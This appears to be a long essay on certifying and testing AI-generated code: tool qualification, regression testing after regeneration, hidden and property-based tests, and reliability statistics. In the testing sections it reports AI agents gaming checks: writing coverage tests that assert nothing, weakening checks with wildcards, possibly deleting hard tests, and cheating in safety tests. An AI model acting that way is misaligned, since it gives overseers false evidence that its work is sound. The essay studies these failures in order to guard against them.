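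A second checking tool helps in one case, when a team working on level A or B software wants to skip some other activity. The team might then qualify two dissimilar checkers at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4. In theory, two unqualified checkers earn no credit, which Pothon writes as "n x 0 = 0". Some projects have still had a pair of unqualified tools accepted for simple jobs such as comparing files.

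Two language models trained on much the same text would be hard to defend as dissimilar under Pothon's conditions. Those conditions rule out shared code libraries, and even two tools written in the same programming language may fail them, because a fault in that language's compiler could affect both. The checker would also have to establish that two differently written programs are equivalent, which is much harder than comparing text.

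### Qualifying only the checker

A team can also leave the generator unqualified and qualify the tools that check its output. DO-330's guidance requires precautions against a single error affecting both the generator and the checker, such as separate development teams or different technical methods. The checker must be qualified to TQL-5, or to TQL-4 if the team uses it to drop tests of level A or B software. It must also cover every verification objective that people no longer check, which a single tool usually cannot do.

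Wei, Zhu and colleagues (June 2026) tried to produce this kind of evidence for generated Java with a research system called FORGE. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write robot controllers in a restricted form of Java from structured requirements. Conventional software then translated the Java into formal models for three verifiers. Dafny checked each transition between operating modes against a contract stating what must hold before and after it. FDR4 searched the whole controller for deadlocks and endless internal loops. Isabelle proved that the controller could always proceed and that certain conditions always held. FORGE turned each failure into instructions for the model's next attempt.

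The three controllers were for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that finds chemical leaks, and they ranged from 221 to 618 lines. Wei and colleagues ran FORGE five times on each, and all 15 runs passed every verifier within two or three rounds. None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed every verifier. In another 15 runs, the model received only compilation and translation errors as feedback, and the final code always failed at least one verifier.

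The single-attempt result may understate the quality of the first drafts. All ten drafts for the chemical robot failed to compile, so they provide little evidence about the verifiers. All ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, which is not necessarily a fault in the robot's behaviour. The runs with partial feedback are better evidence that the verifiers helped.

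FORGE's own translation software, which nobody has qualified, is the weak point for certification. It includes about 9,000 lines of scripts, and a mistake there could make verification succeed on a model that differs from the Java. FORGE also derives the Dafny contracts from the generated Java, so a wrong distance threshold could appear in both the code and its contract. A separate check detects unimplemented requirements but not incorrectly implemented ones. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the output as evidence for an engineer to review.

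FORGE generates Java rather than a formal model partly because a tool that turned such a model into the final code would itself need qualification, under criterion 1 in DO-178C's terms. FORGE's translators only supply evidence about code that people can read. The experiment covered one family of language models and three small, similar controllers, so larger systems remain untested.

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a weak checker can mislead. It describes a coding assistant built by Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, with separate tools to generate, edit and verify code. Developers can run the verifier themselves instead of relying on the model to run it. The verifier searches for text patterns based on automotive coding rules.

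On 574 C functions, the best model's code averaged 1.22 coding-rule violations per function, against 2.45 for AUMOVIO's own production code. The generated code was not necessarily safer. The models tended to check every pointer, while the engineers often omitted the check because another part of the program guaranteed that the pointer was valid, which the verifier could not detect. On C++, where the rules depended more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers did better, with 0.84 violations against 1.25 for the best model. The study did not test whether the generated functions worked.

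Nine AUMOVIO developers then tried the assistant for two weeks. The verifier received four of ten votes for most-used tool and the other two received three each, a difference too small to mean much. Developers also ran the verifier on code they had written themselves. Only one reported that the assistant's output always conformed to the rules. Zinovyeva and colleagues say that production use would need established analysis tools. A pattern search alone could hardly justify the high confidence in error detection that ISO 26262 requires for an exemption from qualification.

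### What regulators and committees have said

NASA's *SWE-146* is a binding requirement whose wording covers any automatic generation of source code. Project managers must plan to verify generated code by the same standards and processes as hand-written code. They must also validate the generator, put it and its inputs and outputs under configuration control, and define where the project may use its code. This goes further than DO-178C, which does not require a team to qualify a generator if the team verifies all the output.

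The NASA handbook's guidance page on AI recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. It covers AI systems in general, but lists SWE-146 among the requirements it extends.

EASA (2026) applied the familiar principle to AI-based tools in a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. According to the paper, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but an organisation that relies on the output without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper explains EASA's approach and creates no new rule. EASA's detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, published in November 2025, were also only a proposal.

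The FAA's roadmap for AI safety sets out principles for AI in aircraft and aircraft operations, including the advice to treat AI as a tool, not a human. It also suggests that AI could generate certification documents. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, quoted that suggestion and examined whether any science supported such uses. Their slides are research by NASA employees, not agency policy. The FAA's *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services* applies to the agency's own employees and contractors, so it does not govern how manufacturers develop flight software.

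The standards committees have concentrated on products that contain AI. EUROCAE, which publishes the European counterparts of DO-178C and DO-330, is preparing ED-324 for "Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". That title describes an aircraft system that contains a neural network, not ordinary flight software that a model helped write. EUROCAE had aimed to publish it by June 30, 2026, but ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) gave the end of the year as the planned date. The same slides list a draft standard more relevant to tool qualification, ISO 22440 on functional safety and AI, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

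The ELISA workshop's introductory slides conclude that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. EASA's paper adds that this is not enough unless the human has a clear and workable role.

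## What does a passing regression test show when the code has been regenerated?

A passing regression test shows that the new version of a program still gives the expected result on one input. After a small edit, developers reasonably conclude much more, because nearly all of the code is unchanged and presumably still works as it did. Regeneration may change all of the code, so a passing test is then evidence of little beyond what it checks.

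### Why a modest test suite is usually enough

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. No team can test every input, and most test suites leave much behaviour unchecked. Suppose users depend on 1,000 behaviours of a program and the tests check 600 of them. An edit that affects ten behaviours will put about four untested ones at risk. The other 396 or so stay the same because nobody edited the code behind them, and years of use have already exposed many of their faults.

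Developers who fix a bug often add a test that would have caught it, so the tests also tend to be concentrated where they are useful, around code that has gone wrong before.

When a test fails, developers can compare the old and new versions to find the likely fault and who introduced it. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) presents 172 real regressions from Python projects, each confirmed by tests that failed on the version that introduced the fault and passed on the version that fixed it. The regressions were traced to 393 lines of code, just over two each on average. The paper kept only those of its 522 candidates that had a clear before and after, so messier regressions are probably underrepresented.

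Two common practices rely on each edit changing only a small part of the code. In test selection, a tool records which functions each test runs, and after an edit it reruns only the tests that run the edited functions. Skipping the rest is safe only if the edit cannot affect them. Bisection finds the version that introduced a fault by testing the one halfway between a version known to work and a later one known to fail, then repeating this on the half where the fault first appeared. With 1,000 versions to search, this takes about ten tests. The developer then reads a single edit, which may be only a few lines long.

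Both practices still work when a model edits committed code, as long as the edits are small. Large edits are harder even for recent models. In *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code from a project, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell as the correct change covered more lines and files.

A model can also rewrite code while making what looks like a small edit. Julien Verlaguet, who created Meta's programming language Hack, gives an example in Tech Lead Journal's *Creator of Meta's Hack*. While splitting up a file, a model replaced a union (everything in either of two sets) with an intersection (only what is in both), and all the tests passed. Verlaguet thinks no human would have made that mistake. A person would normally cut and paste the code, but a model that writes it out again can change it.

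### What regeneration removes

Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, imagines a service that has to start handling failed transactions differently. Agents write a replacement from the requirements, tests and other records, and it passes its acceptance checks. But it lacks a retry safeguard that someone had added to the old code after a production failure, without documenting or testing it.

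The safeguard would probably have survived ordinary maintenance, because few developers delete code they have no reason to touch. Chad Fowler, a programmer whose essays Treude draws on, gives similar examples in *The Phoenix Architecture*. A strange condition may handle a case that caused an outage four years ago, and a seemingly redundant check may work around a bug in someone else's library.

In the example with 1,000 behaviours, regeneration puts all 400 untested ones at risk, while the small edit puts only four at risk. If the model reproduced each with a probability of 99%, it would lose four on average, compared with 0.04 for the small edit. Real losses would be less even, because a model will nearly always reproduce the obvious behaviours and will most often lose odd ones like the retry safeguard, which nothing in the specification suggests. Each further regeneration repeats this risk.

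The tests may also use the wrong inputs for the new code. A sorting routine might use one method for lists of up to 16 items and another for longer lists, and a careful developer would test it with 15, 16 and 17 items. If the regenerated routine switches at 64 items, those tests no longer check the switch, where a mistake is most likely.

Failing tests are harder to interpret too. Many unit tests call internal functions that a regenerated program may not have. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an analysis of coding benchmarks, warns that tests submitted with a code change can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to validate that change rather than to define what any correct solution must do. After regeneration, someone has to work out whether each failure comes from a fault or just a different design.

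Test selection no longer saves anything, since every test reaches new code. For most teams, that only uses more machine time. A more serious problem is that bisection becomes less useful. If the team stored every version, bisection will still find the first bad one, but the whole program may have changed since the version before it.

The team could bisect the history of the specification instead. But the fault may have come from chance in one run of the model rather than an edit to the specification, so the team would have to regenerate the code several times from each version and compare how often the fault appears. A deterministic server would make each version's result repeatable, but an unrelated edit to the specification could still make the fault appear or disappear.

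A team can avoid much of this trouble by regenerating less code at once. If the modules have fixed interfaces, the team can regenerate one and keep the rest. Even after regenerating several, it can swap the old ones back in until the fault disappears, much as Carlini mixed files compiled by GCC with files compiled by Claude's compiler. If a model acts as the compiler and the build doesn't reuse stored translations, every build regenerates the whole program, and the team has to run the full test suite on the exact binary it ships.

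### Experiments with regenerated code

Treude found few published examples of regeneration, and only one in which someone rebuilt the same code repeatedly. In that experiment, Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its intent, past decisions, public interface and evaluations. All three versions passed all 37 evaluations. The records ran to 805 lines, 3.4 times the length of the module, and 453 of those lines were evaluation code. An experiment on one module provides little evidence about reliability, but it suggests how much work regeneration requires, because someone has to write down and maintain what was implicit in the old code.

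In a much larger test, Singla and Davis (2026) chose nine JavaScript and TypeScript packages and, for each, 20 projects that used it. In each project, an agent wrote a local replacement for only the parts of the package that the project needed. Of the 64,634 tests and other checks that passed before the replacements, 64,477 (99.8%) still passed afterwards.

The result is less reassuring when counted by project, because in 14 of the 180 cases, or about one in 13, at least one check that used to pass now failed. The agent could also run the checks and revise its code until they passed, so the 99.8% partly measures how well it satisfied checks it could see. As Singla and Davis point out, a replacement may pass while omitting edge cases that nobody tested. All 20 replacements for nanoid, a package that generates random identifiers, passed every check, but ordinary tests would be unlikely to detect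 whether the new identifiers were easier for an attacker to guess.

In *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026), an agent rebuilt 29 Python libraries from design documents that another model had recovered from the original project, a list of the names that the tests needed, and 30% of the tests. The agent passed about half of the tests it could see but only 34% to 36% of the hidden ones. A team that looked only at the visible tests would have overestimated the pass rate on the hidden tests by about 15 percentage points.

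The low pass rates matter less than the effect of adding documentation, because the agent used a small, fast model and ran out of its allotted steps in 69% of runs. Adding detailed requirements and architecture documents to a short statement of intent did not significantly improve the hidden-test results, but it did make the new library's division into modules more like the original's. The documents may have lacked the details that the tests checked, since a model had written them without seeing most of the source code.

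*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) measured how closely independent regenerations resemble each other. It used 72 code changes that developers at a company had made in conversation with an AI assistant. A model wrote a specification for each change, based on the conversation and the resulting code. Fresh agents then reimplemented the change three times from the specification alone. The study scored the similarity of two versions by their shared sequences of characters, with 1 meaning identical.

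| Pair of regenerated versions | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both passed | 0.888 |
| Both failed | 0.856 |
| One passed, one failed | 0.835 |
| Changes for unrelated tasks | 0.180 |

Paltenghi and Chandra conclude that a gap in a specification leads independent agents to the same wrong solution. Similar text does not fully prove this, because two long changes can be nearly identical and still contain different faults. All the agents also used the same model and started from the same surrounding code. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement between two regenerated versions as evidence that the specification is complete.

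In one of their examples, a cleanup tool had to count records it failed to read separately from records it failed to delete. The developer's summary of the change did not mention this, and an agent that worked from the summary merged the two counts. The summary was adequate for its purpose, which was to help a reviewer who also had the code.

### The case for keeping the specification instead

Supporters of regeneration want to treat the specification as the source and the code as a build product. Their main reason is that old code accumulates shortcuts and poor structure, which a fresh implementation need not inherit. Treude thinks regeneration could eliminate much of this technical debt, though nobody has yet shown that repeated regeneration is safe or economical.

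In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Code a 926-word specification of a coding agent. Claude Code wrote a Python program from it, and that program, given the same specification, wrote another coding agent. Monperrus checked both by hand and found that they met the specification. Monperrus concludes that engineers should review the specification rather than every line of generated code, and that an error in the specification will spread to every implementation.

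Monperrus suggests finding ambiguities by giving the specification to two engineers or two models and checking whether their programs behave alike. Disagreement is informative, but agreement is weaker evidence because the failed versions in AfterVibe closely resembled each other.

*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) reports a test with more regenerations. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote ten programs that price orders and ten that decide whether a user may perform an action. It wrote each program directly in LLVM's intermediate code, using the same specification for each task and without seeing earlier versions. Every pricing program passed 1,013 test cases, and every authorization program passed 1,020.

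These are good results, but for small problems with unusually precise specifications. The pricing specification gives the tax table, the discount thresholds and the rounding rule, but two of its rules conflict when an order with no items comes from an unknown tax jurisdiction. One requires an error for an unknown jurisdiction, and the other requires a total of zero, with no error, for an empty order. Two regenerated programs could treat such an order differently and both pass, unless a test happened to cover that case.

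Neither of Di Santi's programs stores data. If a program does, the format of its records may depend on unwritten decisions, and a regenerated version that makes different decisions could misread existing records. Di Santi calls this "Regeneration Amnesia" and wants each regeneration to produce scripts that convert the old data. Di Santi also expects "specification debt" to replace technical debt, as specifications become outdated or contradictory and tests prove too weak.

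Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at Thoughtworks, had raised related objections a year earlier in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025). Böckeler distinguishes teams that write a specification before the code, teams that also keep it for later changes, and teams that edit only the specification. Böckeler tried Tessl, a tool whose developers were exploring the last approach, and got different code from the same specification on different runs. Böckeler had to keep making the specification more specific to get more repeatable output.

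This reminded Böckeler of model-driven development, in which programmers wrote formal models and conventional generators turned them into code. It never caught on for business software, partly because the models were too constraining. But their fixed format let tools check that a model was valid and complete. Böckeler fears that specifications in plain language could combine the inflexibility of the older method with the unpredictability of language models.

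Böckeler also saw agents ignore instructions. One mistook notes about existing classes for a request for new ones and created duplicates. Current models probably make this mistake less often, since Böckeler's trials date from September 2025. The objection about precision is more likely to hold as models improve, for the reason Keles gave about the note-taking app. Bartz-Beielstein's records are more than three times as long as the code, which suggests that writing down every requirement may not save much work.

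When generating code takes less work, so does ordinary maintenance. Treude cites an informal experiment by Edwards-Alexander, who had agents tidy up a 17,000-line file that agents had written. A later change to the tidied file needed 83% fewer input tokens than the same change to the original. A team that mainly wants to remove technical debt could therefore have a model restructure the old code in small steps, and keep the retry safeguard.

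### When the tests become the target

A test suite is a sample of what the program should do. It is a much worse sample if the code's author has optimised for it, as agents often do by revising their code until the tests pass. An agent that can also edit the tests can make them pass even more easily.

Timson describes one such failure in Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* The company used agents to replace 86 small services, about half a million lines of Go code, with a single TypeScript program. The old services had no tests, so the agents had to write some first. Timson's team asked them to raise coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. Coverage rose, but the tests asserted nothing, and the team deleted the whole suite. A typical test supplied a canned reply in place of another service's, ran the code, and never checked whether the code had called that service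 or what the call contained.

The agents did what raised the coverage number, and people under pressure to raise it have written tests like these too. Timson advises never telling a model to "make the tests pass", because it could satisfy the request by deleting the difficult ones.

How often agents take such shortcuts depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

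These rates cover more than tampering with tests, because the scenarios also include agents that cross a boundary or undermine the purpose of a task, such as one that freed space in a shared build cache by deleting a file another team was using. The differences are still large enough to matter when a team chooses a model. Even 0.8% is one run in 125, and a team that regenerates many modules will make far more than 125 runs.

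Even when an agent doesn't cheat, its code can pass the tests and still be unacceptable. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses a project's own tests to decide whether an agent has fixed a real issue. The maintainers did not know who had written each change. They also reviewed human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR adjusted the results for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

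Reviewers rejected some of the code for poor style, which matters less if the team will discard the code at the next regeneration. But they also rejected code for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem, and those faults are just as serious in code that will be regenerated. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR did not let the agents respond to reviews as a human developer would. Current agents would probably do better, but the tests miss the same kinds of faults whichever model writes the code.

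### Better tests for regenerated code

The simplest improvement is to hide some of the tests from the agent so that it cannot edit them or tailor its code to them. The difference between its scores on the visible and hidden tests shows how far to trust the visible score. Each time the team reports a hidden failure for the agent to fix, the agent can tailor its code to that test too, so the team needs to reserve some tests for the final decision. Hidden tests still miss behaviour that nobody thought to test.

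It also helps if the tests come from a source other than the code's author. Verlaguet locks the code-writing agent out of the tests and has separate AI instances verify its work. This prevents the agent from tampering with the tests, but a second instance of the same model may misread the specification in the same way and write a test that the faulty code passes. A person who knows the system, or an older record such as a list of past outages, is a more independent source. A model from another company may be too, depending on how much the models' errors overlap, which also affects voting among several versions.

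Property-based tests cover many more inputs. The developer states a rule that every result must satisfy, and a tool searches for violations with randomly generated inputs. These tests suit regeneration because a rule about inputs and outputs does not depend on how the program works inside. But rules can be too weak. Di Santi's pricing specification has property-based tests for four rules: the total and the tax must not be negative, the discount must lie between zero and the subtotal, and the subtotal minus the discount plus the tax must equal the total. A program that never applied a discount or tax would satisfy all four. Di Santi's other tests, which compare results with known answers, would catch it.

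Checking exact answers on random inputs requires a second program to compute them. Di Santi compared the authorization programs with an independently written reference. Anyone who maintains such a reference is still maintaining an implementation, even if it never runs in production.

Mutation testing evaluates the tests rather than the program. A tool introduces a small fault into the code, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and runs the tests. If they all pass, they have missed the fault. Paltenghi and Chandra did something similar on a larger scale. They collected the test commands developers ran during their sessions and the behaviours a model extracted from each session, then checked both against code known to be wrong or incomplete.

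| Code under test | Session tests passed | Behaviour checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| The correct change | 100% | 100% |
| About half of the change removed | 42.4% | 47.0% |
| The code before the change | 58.0% | 0% |
| The code for a different task | 51.4% | 1.4% |

Many of the session tests only confirmed that the code compiled or that older features still worked, so they passed on the old code too. They were reasonable checks for a developer who was also reading the code, but would be nearly useless as the only check on a regenerated version. The behaviour checks rejected wrong code much more often, but still accepted nearly half of the incomplete changes.

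Mutation testing is most useful just before a team discards the old code. If a tool had deleted the retry safeguard from Treude's imaginary service and every test had still passed, the team would have learned that no test protected it. Fowler's *The Deletion Test* proposes a similar thought experiment, in which developers imagine deleting the entire implementation and notice whether the idea frightens them. A mutation tool can make that fear specific by listing changes that the tests don't catch. The list will be long and many of the changes will be harmless, so someone who understands the system has to decide which ones need a test.

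Running the old and new versions side by side needs no list of expected results, because the old program supplies them. Timson's team did this after abandoning the first test suite. The same tests ran against the Go services and the new program, using the same kinds of database and message system. A recorder logged every call to another service, database write and message, and a test failed if it left any of them unchecked. The agents then weakened the checks in other ways, such as by using wildcards that accept any value. In one service, 57 of the 108 values matched by wildcards were the same on two identical runs, so the tests could have required the exact value.

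The final suite had about 7,500 tests. Timson reports that the migration took about two weeks and that switching to the new program caused no regressions. This is a company's account of its own project, but it is the best evidence so far that agents can replace a large system. Passing both sets of tests shows agreement only for the cases covered, as Treude points out, so Timson goes too far in saying it means identical behaviour. A comparison would reveal a missing retry safeguard only if some test made a transaction fail in a way that required the safeguard. Replaying recorded requests from real users would cover more cases, though the new version must then run in isolation so that it does not, for example, charge customers twice.

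The old program can also be wrong. Timson's team told the agents to reproduce its bugs, because any improvement would have shown up as a difference that someone had to investigate. Treude's service is a harder case because it is being regenerated to meet a new requirement. A team could first regenerate the service without changing what it does, compare the two versions, and then make a small edit to meet the new requirement.

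The comparison would also be weaker if Mindstone regenerated the TypeScript program. The company has switched off its Go services, and Timson considers the tests that compared the two systems disposable once a service has moved. The TypeScript program would therefore be the reference, and any behaviour lost in the first migration would be missing from both versions.

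## What can statistics say about a generator and about one program it produced?

Statistics can put an upper bound on how often a generator writes faulty programs and, separately, on how often one finished program fails in use. The generator is everything that shapes the code: the model, its settings, the prompt and the tools it calls. Even when a generator has a good record, such as 99 correct programs in 100, a team cannot tell from that record whether the one program it holds is faulty.

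### How often a generator succeeds

Benchmarks usually report a generator's record as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs for a task passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate it. They had a model write *n* = 200 programs for each task, counted the *c* programs that passed, and calculated:

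```text
pass@k = average over tasks of  1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

`C(n, k)` is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen programs fail. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if we instead treat the 30% pass rate as exact and calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83%.

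A high pass@k helps a team only if it can identify a correct program among the *k* attempts. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as the best of *k* attempts, chosen by an oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an output is right, that already knows the tests. One version of their model solved 37.7% of the problems in a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose a program, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model had given the highest average probability.

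A team that keeps regenerating a program needs all *k* versions to work, not just one. If *c* of *n* sampled programs pass, the estimated probability that all *k* versions pass is C(c, k) / C(n, k). When 9 of 10 programs pass, pass@5 is 100%, but the chance that five programs chosen at random all pass is 50%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against the related mistake of setting *n* to the number of test cases run on one program. Ten passed tests are evidence about that program, but the program is still only one attempt by the generator.

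### The limit after a clean record

A team may have run a generator many times without seeing a faulty program. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

```text
p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n     (95% confidence)
```

300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and a claim of under 0.1% takes about 3,000. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

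The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated use. A generator that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 trials in a row about 5% of the time. If a team tries 20 such generators, perhaps with 20 different prompts, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes all 300 trials, and reporting only that one would be misleading.

The bound assumes independent trials. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are not 300 independent trials, because attempts at the same task share its difficulties. Tasks can vary widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that their model had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of passing.

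The tasks must also resemble the work the team will give the generator. Observing no failures on short functions does not set an upper limit on its failure rate for changes to a payment system.

Finally, the generator must stay the same. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a different tool makes a new generator, and its count starts at zero. The old record may still be a reason for optimism, but the formula no longer applies. Customers of a commercial provider may not know when the model has changed. OpenAI promises that its pinned model versions are stable, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) note in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* that nobody has shown how well this holds in practice. They tried to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI models. Only five came with code and data complete enough to run, and none of the five gave fully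 matching results. Most of the 18 failures were due to incomplete materials, so they are weak evidence of how much the models had changed.

### Stable rates and unstable programs

A generator's failure rate can be steady even when its programs vary. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Safety* (July 2026). They had three open-weight models write three separate C++ solutions to each of 851 programming-contest tasks and collected up to two human solutions per task for comparison. They ran the programs with sanitizers, added checks that report memory errors and arithmetic overflow as a program runs.

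| Source | Programs that triggered a sanitizer, lowest and highest of the three generations |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.2% to 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% to 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 9.5% to 10.0% |

The violation rate for the human solutions was 2.6%. After adjusting for how many tests each program passed, Mahmud and colleagues found that the odds of a violation were about twice as high for the models. The models' rates varied little between generations, so one unrepresentative batch is unlikely to explain the gap.

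But the rates do not show whether the same tasks went wrong each time. If a model failed on the same 9% of tasks in every generation, a team could learn which tasks to avoid. If it failed on tasks at random, about a quarter of the tasks would have at least one bad solution among the three, and a clean first solution would not make a clean second one more likely. Either pattern would produce the figures in the table.

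The measured rate also depends on the check. Mahmud and colleagues also ran a bounded model checker, which searches for any input that breaks a safety rule, following each loop for up to ten rounds. The failure rates it measured varied more between generations, by 2.1 to 7.6 percentage points. Among the programs that had tests to run, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280, but both flagged only 120 of the same programs. The model checker also covers inputs that the task rules out, and it produced a verdict for only 40% of the programs. Two runs with identical settings gave different results for 537 programs, because whether the tool finished in time depended on how busy the computer was.

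These were mid-sized models writing short contest programs, so the rates are weak evidence about today's leading models. The distinction between a stable rate and a stable program applies to any model.

### How often one program fails in use

A program's failure rate is the chance that its next input will trigger a fault. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a finished program, which does not change from day to day, is simply correct or incorrect. Its failures look random because its inputs arrive unpredictably.

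The limit of about 3/n therefore also applies to a program, with inputs as the trials, if the team draws its test inputs in the same proportions as real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the result holds only for that pattern of use. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knows how to convert one site's reliability figure into the other's.

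For most software, this kind of testing is practical. To support a claim of less than one failure per million requests, a team needs to run about three million requests without a failure, which takes three and a half days at a tenth of a second each. Deciding whether all three million answers are right is harder. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

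For safety-critical software in civil aviation, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Showing through testing that software meets the requirement, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

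Two papers from 1993 established this limit in different ways. Butler and Finelli considered a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours before its first failure, so 10,000 copies running together would need 114 years to produce one. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the same requirement would take 1.3 years. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

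Littlewood and Strigini asked what an engineer with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for time *t₀* without failing. The chance that it survives a further time *t* is:

```text
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first pass a billion hours of testing without a failure. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million must essentially already have believed, before testing, that the program was that reliable.

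Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Each repair can also add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time again.

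Later work has not removed the limit. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, writes that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not at a low enough level for systems such as avionics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while also stating that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Other kinds of analysis are not a safe substitute for the missing hours of testing. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that expensive analyses supporting such tiny accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong.

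### Can the generator's record stand in for testing the program?

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered nearly the same question about development methods. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, an engineer who had no opinion of it beforehand should put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes. They found this disappointing because no organisation completes many similar projects.

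A language model removes that obstacle. A team can run 300 trials in an afternoon, and the formula then gives 99.7%. But Littlewood and Strigini counted a trial as a success only if the product met its reliability requirement. If the requirement is one failure in a billion hours, each of the 300 programs would need three billion hours of testing before the team could count it as a success.

For committed code, a team can use the generator's record to judge how much to worry about a new program, then collect evidence about the program itself through testing and use. Regenerating the program discards nearly all of the evidence specific to it.

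### The risk of regenerating a hundred times

A made-up example shows how the risk accumulates. Suppose 90% of the versions a generator writes are correct, every correct version passes the acceptance tests, and 5% of the faulty ones also pass. Out of 1,000 versions, 900 are correct and pass, 5 are faulty and pass, and the tests reject the other 95.

```text
accepted version is correct:         0.9 / 0.905          ≈ 99.4%
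100 accepted versions all correct:   (0.9 / 0.905)^100    ≈ 57%
```

A team that generates the program once and commits it takes the 0.6% risk once, while a team that regenerates it for each of 100 releases has a 43% chance of shipping at least one faulty version. A project that uses a model as its compiler and builds ten times a day without storing the translations reaches 100 versions in ten days.

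This assumes the versions fail independently. If they tend to share faults, the chance that all 100 are correct is higher than 57%, but any fault that does occur is likely to affect many of them.

Better tests can reduce the risk. For a 99% chance that all 100 versions are correct, the tests must let through only about one faulty version in 1,100, instead of one in 20. To show that they do, by the same zero-failure formula, the team would have to collect about 3,300 faulty versions and see the tests reject every one. Mutation testing can produce faulty versions in bulk, but its small artificial faults may be easier or harder to catch than those in model-written code.

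The figures also get much worse if the generator has been tuned to the tests, whether in training or because an agent revises its code until they pass. More of the faulty versions then get through:

| Faulty versions that pass | An accepted version is correct | All 100 accepted versions are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 57% |
| 20% | 97.8% | 11% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 90% | 0.003% |

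The third row is not far-fetched, since AfterVibe's behaviour checks accepted nearly half of the incomplete changes.

How far the team can trust an accepted version therefore depends on what it does with rejected ones. If it throws a rejected version away and starts afresh without telling the agent which test failed, an accepted version is still 99.4% likely to be correct. Suppose it instead has the agent repair all 95 rejected versions until they pass, and only half of the repairs make the program correct. The team now has about 948 correct programs out of 1,000 instead of 900. But all 1,000 pass, and the chance that 100 of them are all correct is about 0.5%. The team therefore needs to keep some tests hidden from the agent for the final decision.

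### Estimating error without knowing the right answer

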